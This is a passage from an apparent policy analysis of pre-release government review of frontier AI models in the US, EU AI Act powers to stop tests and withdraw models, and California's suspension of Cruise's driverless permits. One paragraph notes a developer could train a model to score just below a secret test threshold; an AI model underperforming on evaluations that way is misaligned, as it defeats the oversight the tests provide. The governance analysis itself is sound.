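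| Trusted partners | Developer and government choose them together, with no time limit | A small group from 26 June, approved case by case |
| Public release | No approval needed | 9 July, a day after reports of the government's go-ahead |

OpenAI itself said only that it had told the government who was taking part in the preview, which could mean that it sent a list without seeking approval. Other evidence suggests that the government approved the partners. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes them as vetted, and the government has since acknowledged sending AI companies messages that named the partners it had cleared for early access. The earliest message is dated 25 June, the day before the preview began, although it could equally concern Mythos 5, which Lutnick released to selected organisations on 26 June.

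The request also came five weeks before the framework was due. Officials were applying the partner stage of the process before they had finished writing its rules, so the company could not look up the requirements for completing it.

Thirteen days is a short delay, and it may have been worthwhile. If the partners included companies that maintain widely used software, defenders got a head start of nearly two weeks. CAISI's tests may also have exposed a fault that OpenAI then repaired. But outsiders could not tell whether either of these happened or whether the tests found nothing and officials just took 13 days to decide. OpenAI's other customers waited without learning what the delay had achieved, if anything.

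### Could a developer leave?

The order does not require developers to enter the review or stay in it. It contains no penalty for refusing, and OpenAI could lawfully have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June.

The milder consequences of refusal are commercial. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden expect that companies outside the framework may be at a disadvantage when they bid for government contracts or seek early access to federal cybersecurity resources. The law firm Taft suggests in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that taking part may become an industry norm. A company could accept these consequences if a quick release was valuable enough to it.

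The threat of another shutdown is more serious. Kessler told Congress in July that BIS has "tools at our disposal" against companies that stay out of the process, and his listeners knew that one of those tools was a shutdown. The process is not voluntary in the ordinary sense, because the official who would punish a refusal mentioned the punishment while describing it.

Taking part does not protect a company from those tools either. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) points out that Anthropic had given the government a preview of its model and worked with officials to reduce the risks before BIS imposed the export controls. The order has no safe harbour provision promising that a developer who completes the review will be left alone. A developer might reasonably conclude that joining earns some goodwill but no guaranteed benefit.

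Leaving after testing has begun is riskier for a developer than never joining, because it can cut off the testers' access to the model but cannot take back what they have learned. BIS mainly needs a finding of unacceptable risk to send another private letter like the one to Anthropic, and a bad result from a government test would support that finding far better than a secondhand account of a jailbreak. The order calls for limits on how the government may use and disclose what developers share. Those limits might stop testers from passing results to BIS, but the government has not published the framework that would contain their wording.

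A developer could also withdraw selectively, leaving the review on day 10 after a bad result and releasing the model on day 11. The government would know about the result because it saw the tests, but customers might not be able to tell the model from one that was never tested. Companies don't have to publish their results or even disclose that they took part, as CBS News reported in September.

This is an odd distribution of power, because a developer that leaves the review risks retaliation from the government but faces almost no constraint from the public. A modest rule would correct much of this. A developer that begins the review would agree in advance that the government may announce that it began, when it ended, and whether the developer completed it.

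### The case for keeping it voluntary

Ball, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, and Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, argued for a voluntary process in *Kicking the Tires* (2026), a month before the order. They doubt that the president can legally force companies to submit models for review. The most likely legal basis is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets presidents give defence contracts priority, pay for the production of critical materials and collect information from industry. The power to collect information comes closest, but it is usually used to inspect company records for things like weak points in supply chains, and compelling a company to hand over an unreleased AI model is a different kind of demand. Two other statutes they consider, on economic emergencies and on communications, would need even more strained readings.

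They then argue that compulsion is unnecessary because no company wants to be known for skipping the government's tests just before a wave of cyberattacks. They imagine a developer releasing a strong hacking model days before an election and the losing side blaming the model for the result. Two or three weeks of testing would protect the developer from that accusation.

Under the proposal, the government would use the delay to help repair weak systems, so nobody would need to forbid the release. If CAISI found that a model endangered important systems, it would tell the federal cybersecurity agency. That agency's director could then decide that a significant incident was imminent and draw on an emergency fund to help vulnerable organisations, which might include local election offices and small utilities.

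Flexibility is another reason to avoid fixed legal requirements. The NSA can move its threshold as models improve, while a threshold written into a statute could be out of date within a year. Keeping the test secret also has some value, because a developer that knew the exact exercises could train a model to score just below the threshold without making it much safer.

The GPT-5.6 case offers some support for this view. It took 13 days and needed no formal order. A short delay before launch was also far less disruptive than the sudden loss of Fable 5.

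Ball and Frazier defended a process run by CAISI, with a specific time limit and objective evaluations that the public could read about. They thought this would keep mandatory review from being considered. The government still called its process voluntary but dropped most of the features that made their version attractive.

### The case that it is a licence

Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay published on 26 June by the think tank where Ball works, describes the order as creating involuntary licensing in practice. It adds that nobody knows what a company must do to get a licence, including the administration, which had not worked out which safety standards would make it comfortable with a broad release. A few days later, Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) similarly described a licensing regime with rules that officials seem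 to make up as they go. Officials deny that it is a licensing regime, according to the article.

The Center for American Progress, which is well to the left of the Foundation for American Innovation, agrees. It argues that the steps together amount to a licence, though no single step created one. The government decided what standard a model had to meet, who could have it early and when everyone else could. The best evidence for this is that OpenAI waited for approval, since a company that doesn't need permission doesn't usually wait for it.

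OpenAI may still have consented freely. It never tried to refuse, so nobody can know what the government would have done. It may also have thought the request sensible, or valued good relations with its largest potential customer, apart from any fear of BIS. Altman's public disappointment shows that the company would have preferred an open launch, but not that he thought he had no choice.

For a company of OpenAI's size in June 2026, the thirty-day review was closer to a licensing requirement than a voluntary one. The request had no legal force, but any careful board would have treated it as an instruction. The government had just shown that it could shut down a comparable model within hours, and no court had ruled on whether it had the authority to do so.

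If the review is a licence, it is a poor one, because OpenAI had none of the protections that an ordinary licensing law provides. Such a law sets out what applicants have to prove and how long the decision will take, lets them appeal, and usually requires the agency to give reasons for a refusal. The clause that rules out mandatory licensing may even have made things worse for developers, because officials who deny that they are running a licensing system have no reason to offer these protections.

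The lack of published rules also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who lets only one political party's national committee have a new model before an election, or who delays one company's release while letting a competitor his family has invested in go ahead. It gives no evidence that either has happened. The think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that even the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict such models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

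### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Kessler told the House committee on 14 July that the controls on Anthropic's models were a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). Officials finished the framework on schedule at the end of that month but did not make it public.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the framework's details before a White House briefing on 4 August, Semafor reported. The White House planned to share them only with companies in the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies without an invitation therefore still could not find out what they would be volunteering for. An official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast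 them to everyone".

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that companies that have read the framework benefit because they can plan a release around the review, while smaller competitors have to guess. Developers of open models were largely left out of the preview. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes the framework as covering only models whose developers do not release their code. If that is right, the framework leaves out the models that most need a review before release, because nobody can recall published weights.

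The government has also reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports, which were the most obvious way for outsiders to learn what its tests find. The timing is bad for CAISI's reputation because its previous director, Collin Burns, had lost the job after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. CAISI now needs to show how it reaches its conclusions if people are to believe that they are technical.

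An evaluation is supposed to give people a reason beyond the developer's word to believe its safety claims. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that a hidden process cannot do this, since nobody outside knows who the evaluators are or whether their assumptions are sound. If a reviewed model later fails in a hospital, the hospital cannot tell whether the testers missed a flaw or its own staff set the model up badly. Secrecy also makes negative verdicts less credible. If the government holds back a model, the company can blame politics, and the government will have published nothing to disprove it.

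Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed list of hacking exercises, with the methods that got past a model's safeguards, would help attackers. But that risk is a much weaker reason to withhold the length of the review, how officials choose trusted partners, or the procedure for when a developer disagrees with a result.

### The lawsuit over the framework

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested those procedural parts under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) seeks the text of the framework, the terms and identities of the participants, and the criteria for granting access to models, and it expressly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds. The group argues that the information loses value within weeks because each new model passes through the review before the public can learn how the review works. It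 contrasts the government's silence with OpenAI's conduct after a serious security incident in July. The company and two outside evaluators published detailed accounts of that incident within about six weeks.

The complaint also objects that the government has named no statute authorising the review. This objection matters more if the review is not voluntary. Agencies need little authority to test a model that a company freely offers them, as CAISI had been doing for years, but they need much more to decide when a private company may sell its product.

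In September, the two sides agreed to narrow the request. The government then refused to produce the key documents anyway, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. In a letter of 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, withheld all 30 records (60 pages) it had found. But it had to supply an index of them, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes.

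The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another record is a draft executive order from 24 May, with discussion between the cyber director's office and government lawyers about who had authority to do what. The government cites this draft as its record of the legal basis for the review, so it has an answer to the complaint's question about authority but refuses to release it.

The other 28 records are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners that the government had cleared for early access to a model. They run from 25 June to 17 September, an average of one every three days. Government clearance of early customers was therefore becoming routine over the summer, rather than being an improvised exception for GPT-5.6, and it began more than a month before the framework was finished. The government says it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists,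 which suggests developers propose their own customers and officials decide which to accept.

The government is withholding the framework partly under the exemption for national security, which protects properly classified information. Yet in August, the White House official who defended keeping the framework private described it as unclassified. Officials may have classified some or all of it since, or he may have spoken imprecisely. The government also invokes exemptions for cybersecurity information and for confidential advice to the president. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds in the case documents it reviewed.

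Any deadline for the trusted-partner stage, and any terms on which a developer can leave the review, would most likely be in those seven pages. The government said publicly in June that the process would be voluntary, but at the end of October it was still withholding the document that developers outside the process would need to verify this.

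## Powers to stop tests and withdraw models under the EU AI Act

The European Union's rules for halting AI systems are public and provide for reasons, deadlines and routes of appeal, all of which were missing from the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026. Most of these rules are in the AI Act, a 2024 law that EU lawmakers amended in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

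The Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-5.6, can do many different tasks. A system is a product built with a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether goods on sale are safe, supervise most systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office.

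The Act's rules on halting tests largely exclude laboratory testing. Article 2(8), in the copy of the Act kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory, exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The rules therefore apply when a developer tries out a high-risk system on job applicants or patients, but not when it abandons an evaluation on its own servers.

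### Trying a system on real people

Article 60 governs pre-release testing of high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions, including systems used in hiring, lending and border control. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

Under the amended AI Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company sends a testing plan to the market surveillance authority in the country where it wants to run the test. If the authority has not answered within 30 days, the company may treat the plan and the test as approved. In countries whose laws don't recognise approval by silence, the company has to wait for an answer.

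The silence rule keeps companies from waiting indefinitely, but it also lets a test begin even if no official has read the plan. This is a real possibility in the first few years because of delays in creating national authorities, which the European Parliament and Council gave as one reason for postponing other parts of the Act.

A test may last only as long as necessary, and six months at most. The company can extend it by up to six months without the authority's agreement, but must notify the authority beforehand and explain why.

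Participants must give informed consent, and they can leave at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. They can also ask the tester to delete their personal data immediately and permanently. Law enforcement systems can be tested without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not have any negative effect on participants, and the tester must delete their data afterwards.

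The right to leave a test and have one's data deleted is the strongest exit right in the Act, but it can distort the test results. If the applicants a hiring program treats badly are the ones who use this right, the remaining data will make the program look better than it is. Article 60 does not expressly require the company to report how many people left.

The scheme may have few users in the near term. The requirements for high-risk systems start to apply on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Before December 2027, a company can release a hiring program without meeting them, and they will generally not apply to that program later unless its design changes significantly or it is intended for public authorities. A company in a hurry therefore has a good reason to release its program without the formal test.

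### Who can stop a real-world test

When a serious incident happens during a test, the company has the first duty to act. It has to reduce the danger immediately. If it can't, it has to suspend the test until it can, or end the test. It also needs a procedure for promptly recalling the system if it ends the test. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

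Under Article 76, the authority may itself suspend or end a test in its own country, or order changes to it. It may do so after a report of a serious incident, or if it has other grounds to think that the company is not meeting the conditions. Missing consent forms could be enough, even if no one has been harmed. To find such faults, the authority may demand information and carry out unannounced inspections.

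An authority that halts a test must give its reasons and tell the company how to challenge the decision. It also sends them to the authorities in other countries where the company has tested the system, which then decide for themselves. Article 76 sets no limit on how long a suspension may last, and it leaves to national law whether the test can resume while a challenge is pending.

A company may also stop a test for its own reasons, such as disappointing results. The Act limits selective withdrawal by requiring the company to notify the authority that it has suspended or ended the test and to report the final outcomes. Companies register most tests in an EU database, but only the authorities and the Commission can see the entries unless the company agrees to publish them, so a company that abandons a test after a bad result can hide that result from future customers.

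### A serious incident in month three

Suppose a small company has built a program that ranks job applicants and wants to test it with an employer. The company submits its plan on 1 September 2026, hears nothing, and starts the test on 5 October in a country where silence counts as approval. On 14 December, the employer tells the company that the program has rejected almost every woman who took a year off to have a child. If the program is responsible, this is probably a serious incident, because it breaches EU discrimination law.

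| Date | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | The company submits its plan |
| 1 October | The authority's 30 days run out |
| 5 October | The test starts |
| 14 December | The company learns of the rejections and must reduce the danger at once or suspend the test |
| 29 December | Last day to report the incident |
| 5 January 2027 | Last day for the authority to take measures, if the report arrived on 29 December |
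| 5 April | The test ends, unless the company has given notice of an extension |
| 5 October | Latest possible end with an extension |

The company has to report as soon as it establishes that the program caused the rejections, or that this is reasonably likely, and within 15 days at the latest. The limit would be ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. In this case, it also has to inform the national bodies that enforce discrimination law.

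Up to 22 days can therefore pass before the authority has to do anything. Until then, the applicants depend on the company's judgement of whether it has solved the problem. If the company changes the ranking formula on 15 December and concludes that the bias has gone, the test can continue.

Under Article 73, the company must also inform the authorities before it investigates by altering the program in a way that could obscure the cause of the incident. Suspending the test is safer because it protects new applicants without changing the program. Meanwhile, the employer's staff can reread the rejected applications, since Article 60 allows only tests whose results people can reverse or disregard.

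The company loses testing time during a suspension, because no provision in Article 60 pauses the six-month limit. It had 16 weeks left on 14 December and will have 11 if it resumes on 18 January. It can make up the loss by giving notice of an extension, so the time limit is a weak reason to keep a faulty test running.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company develops and tests a system for a limited time, under a plan agreed with the authority. Every EU country must have at least one running by 2 August 2027, although several countries can share one.

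Under Article 57, the authority may temporarily or permanently suspend the testing or the company's participation if the testing reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and no effective mitigation is possible. It must then inform the AI Office.

This condition is harder to meet than Article 76's, where a breach of the testing rules is enough. The difference makes some sense, because officials already working with the company can often get a fault repaired without a halt. But an authority that runs a sandbox has an interest in the sandbox's success, and may be slow to conclude that one of its own projects has failed. Article 57 also directs the authority to use its discretion to support innovation. For real-world tests inside a sandbox, the authority may waive the six-month limit.

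Companies have a reason to stay in the scheme because the authority cannot fine them for breaching the Act if they keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. They remain liable for damage to other people.

The rules for leaving the sandbox do little to prevent selective disclosure. The authority writes an exit report on what the company did and the results, and other authorities must take it favourably into account when they assess the system. The report becomes public only if the authority and the company both agree, and even the Commission needs the company's agreement to read it. A company can therefore use a good report to speed up approval and keep a bad one private. The authority publishes annual reports on its sandbox, which include incidents and lessons, but Article 57 does not require them to identify the companies.

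### Systems already on the market

Once a system is on sale, a national authority can act if it has sufficient reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority first evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most, or sooner if another product law sets a shorter period. The full procedure is on the European Commission's *Article 79* page.

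If the company does not do enough in that time, the authority restricts or bans the system in its country, or has it withdrawn or recalled. Under the Act, these measures are provisional but have no set end date.

Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which also applies under the AI Act, gives the company a right to be heard. The authority must state its exact grounds and explain how the company can appeal. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to comment before it acts. In an urgent case it may act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

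Review at EU level starts when the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states of a national ban. They have three months to object. If nobody does, the ban counts as justified, and authorities in the other member states have to take suitable measures too. If somebody objects, the Commission consults the country and the company, and decides within six months of the notification. If the Commission upholds the ban, all member states have to follow; otherwise, the first country has to lift it. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the deadlines are 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision.

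The company cannot start the EU review itself. It has to persuade an authority or the Commission to object, or else go to a national court. The ban can stay in force throughout the six months the Commission has to decide, and a start-up with a single product might not survive that long. The EU review mainly serves to keep national authorities consistent with one another, so the right to be heard would be more useful to a company in trouble.

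For now, authorities also have fewer grounds for finding a breach, because the requirements for high-risk systems are not yet in force. They can rely on the Act's transparency rules and its list of prohibited practices. A prohibition that took effect on 2 December 2026 covers systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks it by selling a system for that purpose, or by failing to take reasonable precautions against such use when it is foreseeable.

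Article 82 also lets an authority demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The Commission reviews these demands too, with no fixed deadline.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive power to supervise most AI systems whose developer also makes the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT and Claude, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office then has up to four months to reply that it will act or explain why it won't.

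The AI Office must send the company preliminary findings before deciding that the company has broken the rules. It must then publish the decision, including the names of the parties and any penalties. It can also charge a company that disobeys up to 5% of its average daily income for each day of delay.

### General-purpose models

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

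The Commission will usually begin an inquiry by requesting documents under Article 91. It can ask for the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. If this is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models, most likely after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

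*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, allows the European Commission to demand access to a model's weights, its source code, the servers that host it and everything that the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer cannot watch the tests and adjust the model in response.

A developer has no right to withdraw from this kind of evaluation, because it risks a fine if it refuses the Commission access. It could still take the model off the European market after a bad result, but the Commission has five years to fine the developer for an earlier breach.

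The public might not hear about any of this. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) asked the Commission to publish summaries of its findings and to allow evaluation periods long enough for the complexity of the model. He was writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The adopted regulation contains neither provision, so the AI Office has to publish any decision that ChatGPT breaks the rules for systems, but the implementing regulation does not require it to publish an evaluation of the model inside ChatGPT.

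Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although the article calls these requests, the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with them.

As Article 93 is worded, the Commission needs less evidence to request the withdrawal of a model than to request a milder measure. It can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level. A request to withdraw or recall a model only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article would let the Commission have a model withdrawn without evaluating it. I doubt that a court would accept that reading, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, and it would be odd to need stronger evidence to request a new filter than to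 ban a model.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make those commitments binding and close the matter. Most serious cases will probably end this way, since the Commission gets a quick result and the developer can keep selling the model. The commitments must address a systemic risk, which should make it harder for the Commission to extract promises on unrelated subjects.

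Article 94 gives model developers the same right to be heard as companies that sell systems. When the Commission is considering a fine, it must allow a longer period for a written reply, at least 21 days, and the developer's outside lawyers and experts can see most of the file. A developer can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's courts within two months. The decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

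### Interim measures

An evaluation followed by a dialogue could take months. The implementing regulation therefore includes a faster power in Article 5(3), which lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It can keep a model off the market on three conditions:

- the matter is urgent;
- there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects;
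- the evidence suggests, at first sight, that the developer has infringed the Act.

The Commission consulted on a draft from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to the law firm CMS (2026). It adopted the draft clause quoted in PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* essentially unchanged, and the clause took effect on 10 August.

Uuk strongly supported the clause, because a fault in a general-purpose model can spread quickly to the companies that build on it and to their users. He asked for the clause to state explicitly that the power covers models already on the market. He also asked for it to allow the power to be used after proceedings have opened, since an investigation of a complex model may take a long time and the danger may emerge during it.

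The Commission made neither change. The first omission matters little, because preventing a model from being "made available" can reasonably include stopping its continued sale, and the regulation gives that measure only as an example. The second leaves a small gap. If officials discover a danger during a case, they can no longer rely on Article 5(3), but they can still request a withdrawal under Article 93. The adopted text does require independent experts to declare their interests, which Uuk had also wanted.

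Article 5(3) sets no maximum length for an interim measure and no date for reviewing it. The developer may also have to wait until after the measure is imposed for a hearing, because Article 18 allows an authority to act before hearing the developer on nearly the same grounds that justify an interim measure. Almost any case urgent enough for an interim measure will therefore be urgent enough to postpone the hearing. The developer's main protection is then prompt review afterwards.

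CMS advised developers to prepare early because the access powers are broad and the rules on how developers may respond are strict. A developer challenging an interim measure would have a better argument if it disputed the Commission's legal authority. The Act does not mention interim measures against models. The Commission created them in a regulation based on two articles of the Act that let it arrange the details of evaluations and of proceedings that lead to fines, and a ban on selling a model arguably goes beyond such details. By contrast, the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, explicitly grants the power to impose interim measures and requires each one to run for a specified period. The Commission could answer that Article 93 of the AI Act already allows it to have a model withdrawn, and that Article 5(3) of the regulation only lets it act sooner.

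The power also requires an apparent infringement, so it does not cover a dangerous model whose developer has followed every rule. It may be hard to use before release, because the Act exempts most testing and development, leaving developers few duties to break until their models are on the market. This weakness matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once released.

### What the Code of Practice adds

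The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, partly fills this gap because it applies before release. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter promise to decide in advance how much systemic risk they would accept from a model. They may develop, release or use the model only if its risk meets that standard. If it does not, or soon will not, they must reduce the risk before continuing. This can mean withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. They then add safeguards and assess the risk again.

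The developer sets the standard, tests its own model against it and judges the result, so a lax developer could sign the code and never have to stop. The promise still has some value because signatories must write down their criteria and send them to the AI Office. If a developer releases a model that fails the developer's own test, officials can compare the release with those criteria.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. The European Parliament and Council say such codes have limited legal effect, since following one does not automatically count as complying with the Act. If the Commission has judged a code adequate, however, a developer can use it to help show compliance. A developer that breaks a promise to stop can no longer rely on the code in this way and gives the AI Office a good reason to begin an evaluation.

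### Use of the powers so far

The Commission does not appear to have used any of these powers against a general-purpose model by early December 2026. It had been able to impose fines for only four months by then. Outsiders cannot be sure whether it has requested documents or begun an evaluation, because it does not have to announce either step. A forced withdrawal would be much easier to notice, since every European customer would lose access to the model.

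## California's suspension of Cruise's driverless taxi permits

On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors, to stop operating driverless cars in the state. Three weeks earlier, a Cruise taxi had dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. The order shut down a commercial driverless taxi service, which Cruise never resumed.

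### Three permits

California law sets the stages of release for automated vehicles. The DMV issues one permit for testing with a driver at the wheel, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment, which means any use outside a testing programme. A company needs a deployment permit before it can charge passengers.

When Cruise was expanding, the 2018 rules did not require a company to complete a set amount of testing at one permit stage before applying for the next, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. The DMV added minimum testing distances in April 2026.

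| Permit | Testing required first, since 2026 | Cruise's permit after 24 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | None | Still valid |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles with a driver | Suspended |
| Deployment without a driver | 50,000 more miles without a driver | Suspended |

These distances are for ordinary cars, while heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each testing stage. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the new deployment rules, also requires an applicant to describe its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. To expand into a new area later, a company needs an amended permit and, for an ordinary car, at least 25,000 more test miles.

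Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that a robotaxi company must also meet the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which did not change in 2026. In August 2023, the commission let Cruise run a commercial service around the clock. San Francisco had asked the commission to expand such services incrementally, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023).

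Within days of the commission's approval, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and stalled at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only legal power was to suspend or revoke a permit. It thought this too drastic and instead got Cruise to agree to halve its fleet.

### What the DMV saw of the crash

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then drove about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles per hour, with her underneath. Its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car was pulling over out of traffic.

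The Nissan driver fled, and early news reports blamed only the Cruise car. Cruise's leaders spent the night trying to correct those reports. By the next morning, more than 100 employees had received information about the dragging, but nobody from Cruise mentioned it at the 11:30 meeting with DMV officials.

The two sides disagree about what the officials saw on video. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage ended when the car first stopped. Several Cruise employees remembered playing a full 45-second version over a bad internet connection, though one shared the DMV's recollection. A forensic examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive.

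The employees' accounts come from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the utilities commission. Cruise and General Motors hired the firm, which interviewed 88 current and former Cruise workers but no regulators. The firm concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video or tried to, that the connection may have hidden the dragging, and that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. It also concluded that Cruise should have told the DMV about the dragging in words, whether or not officials saw it in the video.

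I find that last conclusion more convincing than the one about intent. Some employees told the investigators that colleagues had been relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging. This doesn't prove that anyone had planned to hide the dragging, but it suggests that people at Cruise knew the DMV had missed something important, and they did not correct the mistake.

City officials had a better connection that afternoon, so they saw the car move a second time and asked about it. The DMV learned of the movement only later, from another government agency, and demanded the full footage on 10 October. Three days later, Cruise showed the DMV a different recording, which left out footage from the low front cameras that had captured the dragging most clearly. DMV officials objected, and Cruise then uploaded the 45-second video.

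### An immediate suspension with no end date

The DMV suspended the deployment permit on the grounds that Cruise's vehicles were not safe for public operation, since one had moved with a person beneath it, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It suspended the driverless testing permit in a second *Order of Suspension* (2023), reasoning that the test cars might behave the same way and that Cruise's omission had made it harder to judge their safety.

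Both suspensions took effect immediately, and police could impound any car that Cruise operated in violation of them. Cruise had no formal warning, though a political consultant had passed on a rumour the evening before. On the morning of the suspension, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the DMV's director to ask for another solution. Cruise received the order at 10:28 am, just as the DMV announced it publicly.

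Cruise could contest both suspensions. It had five days to request a hearing on the deployment permit, which the DMV would then have to hold within 21 days, and 60 days to request one on the testing permit. Neither request would have paused the suspension, and the testing permit hearing would have been before the DMV's own director or a representative. An appeal to the department that made the decision can help correct factual errors, but it is weak protection if the department has already made up its mind.

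The California DMV wrote in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) that "there is no set time for a suspension." To get its permits back, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies. With the order, the DMV sent questions about the root cause of the crash, the changes Cruise had made and tested, and why it had not shared complete data at the start. Cruise therefore knew much more about the case against it than Anthropic did after Lutnick's first letter. But the orders set no deadline for the DMV to decide on a request for reinstatement.

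The DMV let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a driver, so the company could continue working on its cars in California. The suspension did not apply in other states, but on 27 October Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, that it was pausing driverless operations everywhere to rebuild public trust. NHTSA had opened an investigation on 16 October but had not ordered the pause.

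### Recall, fines and the end of the service

On 2 November, nine days after the suspension, Cruise filed a recall covering 950 of its automated driving systems. It had developed a software update that would have kept the car still after the October crash, and it promised to install the update before any driverless car returned to the road. Cruise took much longer to deal with the consequences of what it had told regulators than to fix the software.

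NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete crash reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). Two months later, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay another $500,000 and to report annually on a new safety compliance programme, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years. The company's first written report left out the dragging, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2024). Yet Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video on the same day. The charge did not concern the DMV meeting, but the admission of intent makes Quinn Emanuel's more charitable account harder to accept.

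Eleven employees involved in the briefings left Cruise, and in December 2023 the company announced that it was cutting 24% of its workforce. General Motors announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise, and in February 2025 the company confirmed that its taxi service would not return. General Motors still uses the technology in its driver-assistance system.

The suspension contributed a great deal to General Motors' decision to stop funding Cruise, but does not explain it alone. It closed the San Francisco service and shelved Cruise's expansion plans, and the nationwide pause followed within three days. But Cruise itself decided to pause outside California, and General Motors kept funding the company for about a year afterwards.

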